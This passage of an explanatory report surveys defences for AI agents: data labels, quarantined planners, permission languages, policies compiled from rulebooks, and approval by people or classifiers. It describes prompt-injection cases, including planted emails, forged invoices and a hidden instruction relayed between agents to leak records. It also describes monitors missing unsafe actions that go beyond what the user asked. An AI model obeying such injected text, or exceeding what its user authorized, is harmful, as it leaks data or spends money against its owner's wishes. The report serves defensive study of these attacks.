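Suppose the agent reads the payroll file and then emails a vendor, "Please deliver on Tuesday." If the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the director earned less, the email reveals something about the director's pay. Whether it does depends on what the agent would have written in other runs, which the monitor cannot observe. Schneider therefore concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the rule that secrets stay secret. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email after reading the payroll file", but this also blocks emails that reveal nothing.

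Labels on data allow finer rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that record who may read a piece of data and whether its source is trusted. Anything computed from the data inherits the label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A result that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with the rule for that tool.

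These labels track data that the agent passes on, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

Language models make labelling harder, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input shaped the output. The cautious solution is to give the whole output the strictest label of anything the model has read. But then a single untrusted email makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted, and a rule against payments with untrusted details stops it from paying anyone.

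### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, avoid this problem by using two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this separation is meant to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

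CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short Python program before any tool runs. For the request "Pay this morning's invoice from Northside Paper", a simplified program might be:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Northside Paper", date=today)
amount  = quarantined_model("total due", email)
account = look_up_register("Northside Paper")
pay(account, amount)
```

If the email also says "send $150 to this other account", nothing happens, because the plan has no line for it. CaMeL has a separate check in case a careless planner takes the account number from the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the program that runs the plan records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that can inspect these records. A policy for `pay` can refuse any account number that did not come from the register.

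An attacker who forges the invoice can still change the amount, because the amount appears only on the invoice. A policy that required a trusted amount would block every invoice, so the owner also needs the $200 cap.

FIDES plans one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward the emails to the owner.

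When the next step depends on what the emails say, the planner can send the quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as the yes-or-no question "Does any email ask to move Thursday's delivery?" A malicious email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. If the planner opens the emails itself, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can refuse payments. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

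### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks in the AgentCap tests, has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated workspace, bank, travel service and Slack, and about 35 goals for hidden attacks. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on every pairing of a task and an attacker goal from the same environment. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because the planner could open the variables. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any attacks.

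The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it seems. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but an office owner has no list of the fields attackers will use. The researchers also left out a few attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, partly because the policies allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

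The policy checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are supposed to prevent. A better model will not fix those failures. GPT-4o failed other tasks because it confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

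*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Task performance fell much further in later AgentDojo tests by Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), reported in *ToolFence*. Using the model Qwen3-max, they found that CaMeL cut successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a subset of tasks they timed, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an agent with no defence. Their own system, ToolFence, also stopped every attack, completed 64.3% of clean tasks and took 1.6 times as long as the undefended agent. It uses one language model to draft the permissions and another to review exceptions, so its decisions are less predictable than CaMeL's.

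Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and CaMeL's policies. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, the plan broke no policy but did not do what the user wanted.

Having to plan without seeing the data seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no policies, so the drop came entirely from planning this way. Someone also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes its program before seeing any.

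AgentDojo's attacks are now too easy for some models. In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks that adapt to their target have worked on every leading model researchers have tested them on. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore added new cases, and 17.5% of the new attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. An owner could reasonably choose PromptArmor for an agent that books meeting rooms and CaMeL for one that moves money.

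CaMeL's approach may also depend on tools with clearly separated arguments. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the approach to agents that type commands into a terminal and found no measurable reduction in attacks, though this result applies only to that adaptation.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added a step that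 emailed the records to the outside address.

Their fix splits each request into two parts. The first is an instruction that the receiving planner can read, which must not depend on any tool's output. The second is everything else, passed as variables that the planner cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none when requests were split. On AssetOpsBench, splitting requests lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

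### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's plans also offer a way around Schneider's limit, because that limit does not apply to tools that can examine a program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the plan into an automaton and checks every path through it. For example, the office could require that every order the agent places is later entered in the accounts. A monitor watching the run could never find a step that breaks this rule, but CaMeLoT can find a path on which the entry is missing. It rejects the plan before the agent orders anything and returns the faulty path to the planner, which can then write a better plan.

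In a test with an agent that responds to security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that opened a ticket and never resolved it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, which is unsurprising because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT cannot replace run-time checks. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, but the other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs. A plan that includes the bookkeeping step can also fail because the accounting service is down.

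### Permissions that run out

Agenra, the language that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues designed, combines labels with permissions that the agent uses up. A simplified rule for paying one Northside invoice might be:

```
resolve account:
  LookUpRegister(vendor: "Northside Paper") -> account_number

payment.send(@account) {
  where: { amount: range(0, 200) }
  quota: 1
}
```

The account number can come only from that lookup in the register. If a later lookup returns a different number, Agenra accepts neither for the rest of the task. It deducts the payment from the quota before the payment tool runs and does not add it back if the tool fails, since a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through.

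Agenra's quotas count uses, not dollars, so they cannot express the $500 weekly limit. They can ban repeat purchases by allowing one order per item, but they don't reset on a schedule, so the owner would have to start a new task each week.

Permissions that run out make a policy harder to edit. Suppose an agent should delete files A and B once each. Its policy has two permissions, and the monitor always charges the first one that fits:

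1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

Somebody then widens permission 1 to "delete A or B, once".

| Sequence | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A | Second deletion refused | Allowed |

Under the widened policy, deleting A uses up permission 1. Permission 2 covers A but not B, so the agent can delete A again but cannot delete B to finish its job. The edit has created both a loophole and over-blocking. Testing each deletion separately, or testing only B followed by A, would have revealed neither problem.

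A better method for choosing which permission an action uses up would not always help. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete A or B but not both, another lets it delete A or C but not both, and the agent starts by deleting A. Whichever permission the monitor uses up, the agent can no longer delete one of B and C, and the one it will need cannot be predicted when A is deleted.

Agenra instead checks each edit before anyone installs it. It looks for a way to match the old permissions' counters with the new ones, so that whenever the old policy could cover a call, the new one can too, and the counters still match afterwards. If Lean verifies the match, every sequence of calls that used to work still works. Of the 51 edits that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every required sequence and none of the 30 that did not. A typical check took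 about a tenth of a second. Failing the check does not prove that an edit breaks anything, so Agenra might reject harmless changes to other policies.

A certified edit can still be unsafe. Raising a quota from one payment to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent pay the same invoice twice. Agenra can check for such problems by searching all sequences up to a chosen length, but the number of sequences grows quickly with length. In one example with six tools, searching up to six events took under a second, and up to eight took more than two and a half minutes.

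The proofs assume that Agenra handles one call at a time and that outside services give the same answers under both policies. Handling one call at a time prevents simultaneous payments from exceeding a quota, but an agent with ten independent orders has to wait for each one to finish before starting the next. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, or the labels that the application's developers assign. If the vendor register contains a fraudster's account number, Agenra can enforce the policy correctly and the payment will still go to the fraudster.

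Ordinary code can enforce the same rules. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also wrote one of their Agenra policies for CaMeL's policy engine, adding the record-keeping by hand. Both versions made the right decision in all 416 test cases. The CaMeL version was shorter (70 lines versus 116) but had more branches (13 versus three). Agenra's advantage is that it can automatically check edits to the declared quotas.

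### A rule that was missing

That policy was for an agent that must send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. A tool called `Sanitize` copies the approved fields and labels the result "Public". The original policy required that the message be public, that Alice's address come from the company directory, and that the agent send no more than one message.

But other text in the system was also labelled "Public", including text that an attacker could write. The agent could send that text to Alice and use up its only permitted message, so she would never get the report. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues closed this loophole with one more rule:

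```
origin report_body { via: Send  argument: body  producer: Sanitize }
```

The new rule requires the message to come from `Sanitize`. In a replay of calls recorded in earlier trials, the original policy allowed five messages that came from elsewhere. The new rule blocked all five and still allowed each of the six legitimate ways to order the steps.

The new rule checks which tool produced the message, but not what that tool was given. The agent can still run `Sanitize` on the attacker's text and send the result. Another origin rule, requiring the input to `Sanitize` to come from the tool that reads the report, prevents this. Agenra could not have derived either rule from the rest of the policy, because nothing in it required the message to Alice to be the report.

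## Turning a request or a rulebook into a policy

A requirement like the one about Alice's report usually comes from an organization's rulebook or from the request that starts a task. An organization can translate its rulebook into a policy once and apply that policy to every task. A language model can instead draft a new policy for each request, before it reads any email or web page that might contain an attack.

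### Four hand-written checks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how an agent performs when the rulebook is only in its prompt. They used the same simulated airline as Yu and colleagues. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, succeeded in 29.6% of attempts. In 78% of the failures, the final bookings were wrong but no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures were probably ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, rather than broken rules.

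Reddy and colleagues then wrote four checks in ordinary code. One check looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip before a booking is cancelled. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment.

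People can get rules wrong even when they write only a few by hand. Almost all of the gain with GPT-4o-mini came from the cancellation check, which refused 161 calls, all correctly, while 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were wrong. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules, extra checks did not help, and a bug in them blocked some corrected requests.

### Compiling a rulebook

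NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, uses a language model for the translation and ordinary code for the other steps:

1. Code splits the rulebook into clauses.
2. The model turns each clause into candidate rules. A candidate names some tools and a condition for blocking them. The model must choose the condition from a list that a person has prepared. It translates the rulebook five times.
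3. Code checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects it if not. A rule survives only if most of the five translations contain it.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks flight changes when the cabin is basic economy. While the agent works, the monitor takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

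The checks in the third step caught many faulty candidates:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

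The shop's rulebook requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated. That included the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have used any tool.

After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped rare candidates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not work.

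With the compiled rules in place, the share of changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent made a third as many changes because NOMOS blocked so many. It still completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% before, though chance could explain the difference. The shop agent completed about as many tasks as before.

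### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

A rule can pass all of these checks and still not match its clause. One clause in a telephone company's rulebook requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned it into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the company wants to send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without NOMOS had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

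Replay does not reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule blocks no actions. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. Rules that are too weak are just as hard to spot. In a test with travel tasks, the written policy allowed only calendar events that the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, the rule let through a calendar event that an attacker had planted.

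The basic-economy rule is too strict. The airline lets these passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but cabin and flight changes use the same tool, so NOMOS blocks both. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

Sometimes the rulebook itself is unclear. When a second model judged a sample of calls, 24 of its disagreements with the hand-written rules were about whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes announced together, which somebody at the airline has to decide.

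In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. Some tasks, such as summarizing an article that Bob posted, need a link that the agent gets by reading rather than from the user. An automatic repair caused part of the loss by substituting a broader condition for one that could never apply. Without the repair, the agent completed 57.1% of tasks, but 14.3% of attacks succeeded.

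### Drafting Cedar with a solver

AgentCore, the agent service from AWS, lets an administrator describe a policy in ordinary language, and a model drafts it in Cedar. The validator checks the draft against a schema that software generates from the tool descriptions, and the solver looks for mistakes such as a policy that allows everything. The model then uses these results to correct its draft. AWS reports a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no figures. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop that starts from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organization's policy documents.

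The solver can also find conflicts between policies. In AWS's example, one policy allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition takes priority, so the first policy has no effect. The solver can report this conflict, but it can't determine which policy the administrator wanted.

Many drafting errors cause no conflict. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that grants access to `project-*` when the author meant only `project-data/*`. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that drafted Rego in one attempt. Of the policies that should deny access, the model got 62.5% wrong. Where access depended on who owned a record, 60% of the drafts left that condition out. A rule for "the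 assigned nurse" can easily become a rule for every nurse and still compile.

### A new policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google system that drafts a policy when a task begins. The drafting model receives the request, the tool documentation and information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files. For Alice's request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the policy allowed her agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also banned deleting emails. The agent could send any email that met these conditions, with any text in the body.

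On 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 without any policy, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with a request that the agent forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

A policy drafted in advance doesn't suit a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the drafter cannot read the email. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can change the policy during the task. A solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If so, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

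Suppose a to-do list in an email asks the agent to post a summary on Slack. Permission to post is new, so it needs approval. Once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, Progent can automatically limit messages to that name. If another email then causes the model to propose permission to send the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the extra permission.

On AgentDojo, Progent's initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. With policy updates, the rate was 1.0%, even though every permission the updates added was approved in the test. Only 6% of updates added any permissions.

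The wording of a request limits how precisely a policy drafted from it can restrict an agent. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so the policy could not restrict payments to that account and allowed payments to the attacker's.

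ToolFence, from Li and colleagues, tries to close this gap by giving every argument one of three bindings:

- An *attested* argument must match an exact value in the request or in a trusted record.
- A *derived* argument must come from the output of a particular tool, such as the one that opens the bill.
- A *free* argument is the agent's choice.

Each permission also has a call budget. If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, the amount is attested, the recipient is derived from that bill, and the budget is one call. A payment to an account number from another email fails the check. But if an attacker can change the bill itself, the payment goes through.

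In a test on another benchmark, removing the bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing ToolFence's second model, which reviews exceptions, lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. In a third test, all five unauthorized calls that got through came from one task. The request itself gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord, so the binding worked correctly in allowing the calls.

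### "Restock the kitchen, nothing fancy"

Suppose the office's owner gives the purchasing agent this instruction. A drafter can work out that the agent needs to search catalogues, place orders and pay for them, and does not need to edit the vendor list. The vendors, account numbers and spending limits come from the office's standing rules. The drafter has to guess most of the rest. In a simplified form of Progent's language, the result might be:

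```
allow place_order when
  vendor in [Northside Paper, Harbour Office]      vendor list
  item in [coffee, tea, milk, sugar, dish soap]    guess
  unit_price <= 15                                 guess
  quantity <= 4                                    guess
```

Each guess can go wrong in either direction, as can a limit on the number of orders:

| Guess | If it is too loose | If it is too tight |
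|---|---|---|
| Products | "Anything for a kitchen" includes an espresso machine | The list above leaves out paper towels |
| Price per item | $40 allows a $38 bag of single-origin coffee | $15 blocks the office's usual $18 bag |
| Quantity | Four of each may overfill a full cupboard | Four is too few if the office drinks ten cartons of milk a week |
| Number of orders | With no limit, the agent can order again tomorrow | A limit of one blocks a second order if the first vendor has no milk |

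ToolFence would limit the number of orders with its call budget, but its bindings do not include "at most $15". Restricting the products would also be difficult, because the word "coffee" is not in the request and the drafter cannot attest it from there. If the office keeps a stock list, the drafter can require items to be on it. Without a list, the drafter might leave the item unrestricted, and the agent could order anything.

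A drafter would guess better with a record of the owner's past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested how well a model could predict whether people would let an agent use their data. The model was right 66.9% of the time with no history, and one to four earlier decisions improved its accuracy by 10.8%. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time. A drafter could therefore act on the confident predictions itself and ask the owner about the others.

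The standing rules should still apply whatever the drafter guesses. Progent lets the owner write fixed rules that take priority over the draft. But if a fixed rule allows payments up to $200, Progent accepts any such payment without checking the draft, so the draft's limits for the kitchen have no effect. The owner should instead forbid payments above $200.

### What a solver can prove about a draft

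A solver could prove that the kitchen policy never allows an item above $15, or that a version with a $40 limit never allows one above $40. Both policies are consistent, and neither formula shows which price the owner would call fancy. But the solver can find an order that one allows and the other denies, such as the $38 coffee. Asking the owner about that order is probably more useful than asking whether the policy looks right.

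*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses what the requirements mean before proving that a policy meets them. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each one. The system combines them into "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. For the kitchen, a floor might require the policy to allow coffee up to $15, and a ceiling might forbid any item over $25. A model then drafts the policy, and a solver checks it against the floors and ceilings. A draft with a price limit anywhere from $15 to $25 would pass.

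Vatsa and colleagues' results show the gap between a consistent policy and an intended one. When their benchmark supplied the formal target, AutoCedar met it in all 221 tasks. On 200 cases with a separately prepared correct policy, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model drafted policies without AutoCedar.

The reviewer has to catch a misreading before the solver starts work. In one example, a musician lets "band members" download an unreleased album. If the reviewer accepts a simple role called "band member", members of any band can download it. The later checks all use that role, so they can't detect the mistake.

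Another model can help by comparing each rule with the sentence it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 650 deliberately inserted errors, and the better of two models found 94.6%. Real errors were harder to catch. Together with some fixed checks, the same model flagged 75 of 714 sentences for review, including 26 of the 31 with real errors. This greatly reduces how much a reviewer has to read, but the comparison only helps if the original sentence states the requirement. If a user asks for "nothing fancy", for example, the request contains no price to check the rule against.

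### Whether people catch the mistakes

In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a person reviewed every policy and no attacks succeeded. Careful review can achieve this, but ordinary users may be less careful.

Conseca gives a plain-English reason for each rule, which should make review easier. In Alice's case, the reason is that the recipient must be one of the work users on her email list, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. A user who reads only the reason would miss the difference. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that each reason matches its rule.

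*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without a professional software background. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data). They then supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group's rate of blocking those 7 actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually.

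Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked, so the rules were rarely the direct cause. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Yan's participants wrote their own rules, so the study does not show how well people find errors in a policy that a model has drafted. But a drafting model that asks the owner about every doubtful guess would depend on the same kind of approval.

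## Judging intent when the action is about to happen

The "ask" rules that most of Yan's participants preferred may suit the sixth requirement of the office-supplies task, that the agent buy only what the office needs, at a fair price. On Monday the owner cannot know that the kettle will break on Wednesday, or what a new one will cost. By Wednesday afternoon, a person or a model can check the order against the broken kettle and a few other shops' prices.

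### What rules and standards cost

Legal scholars call a command like "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" a rule and one like "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when someone works out what the command requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone drives. Under a standard, each driver has to estimate what is reasonable, and a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write but less to apply. Because a command is written once but applied in every case, the extra cost of writing a rule is worthwhile for common situations but not for rare ones.

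"No payment above $200" is a rule, and "a fair price" is a standard. Suppose the owner's time is worth $50 an hour. Writing a list of permitted products, with a maximum price for each, takes four hours, and checking one order by hand takes three minutes. The list will also block some things the office needs and allow some it doesn't, and these mistakes cost money. The costs of mistakes below are invented.

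| | Writing | Applying, per order | Mistakes, per order | Total for 6 orders | 100 orders | 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | $200 | $0 | $1.00 | $206 | $300 | $700 |
| Owner checks | $0 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $18 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Model checks | $0 | $0.02 | $1.50 | $9 | $152 | $760 |

The list breaks even with the owner's checks after 100 orders. The office would reach that number within a year for paper and toner, which it orders twice a week, but would need almost 17 years for furniture, which it orders six times a year.

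Two cents is a realistic price for the model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $0.019 per task for a model that approves a coding agent's commands. At that price, nearly all of the model's cost comes from its mistakes, and the list becomes cheaper only after about 385 orders. If the model's mistakes cost no more than the list's, the list would become cheaper only after 10,000 orders.

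Kaplow separates the level of detail from the choice between rules and standards. With a more expressive permission language, the owner can write more detailed rules but still has to write them before knowing about the kettle.

### Why the owner's instructions stay incomplete

Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people rarely write one. They cannot foresee every situation, drafting the extra terms may cost more than it saves, and a court cannot verify some facts. All three apply to "what the office needs". The owner did not foresee the broken kettle and does not want to price 300 products, and a monitor cannot observe whether Ben's back hurts enough to justify a new chair.

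People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later or expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them. An "ask" rule leaves this kind of gap.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, but their central example applies to permissions too. A worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to consult such outside norms as well.

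Today's language models have learned many of these norms. A model could probably infer that "restock the kitchen, nothing fancy" excludes an espresso machine. But norms depend on the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Similarly, an espresso machine might be a reasonable purchase for an office that often entertains clients.

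### How well people judge

Smartphone users had to make similar decisions before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of Android by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, or understood them.

The best recent data come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

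To test whether people check what they approve, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Still, the lower rate later in a session is what we would expect if people tire of reading prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

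Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the user's files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what people want. A system that learns the owner's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn to approve whatever the owner approves when tired or rushed.

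Better approval prompts help people judge an agent's requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained complete invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
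|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. For the office, "Pay Northside Paper $64?" is a poor prompt because it leaves out that the cupboard still holds twelve boxes of paper and that the last order cost $48. Real owners would probably do worse than the volunteers, because they see far fewer bad requests and have less reason to look for them.

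Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to stop them from approving actions they didn't request. Some of Yan's participants reviewed every action, while others reviewed only those that a model had not approved by itself. The model sent all seven actions that went beyond the user's request to the second group for review. That group approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Half of the second group accepted $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, although some may have wanted it.

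### How well models judge

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier replaces most permission prompts. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorized the next call. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged calls.

A classifier can block a harmless action or allow a harmful one. In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. It allowed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the later study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

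In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether "restock the kitchen" covers a $38 bag of coffee is a similar problem.

Error rates depend heavily on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a computer that also runs other people's jobs. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. It missed some unsafe actions because it does not check edits to files inside the project, and the agent often made its changes that way. But it also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji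 and colleagues stress that their tasks were much harder than ordinary use, so this result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested a version from the spring of 2026.

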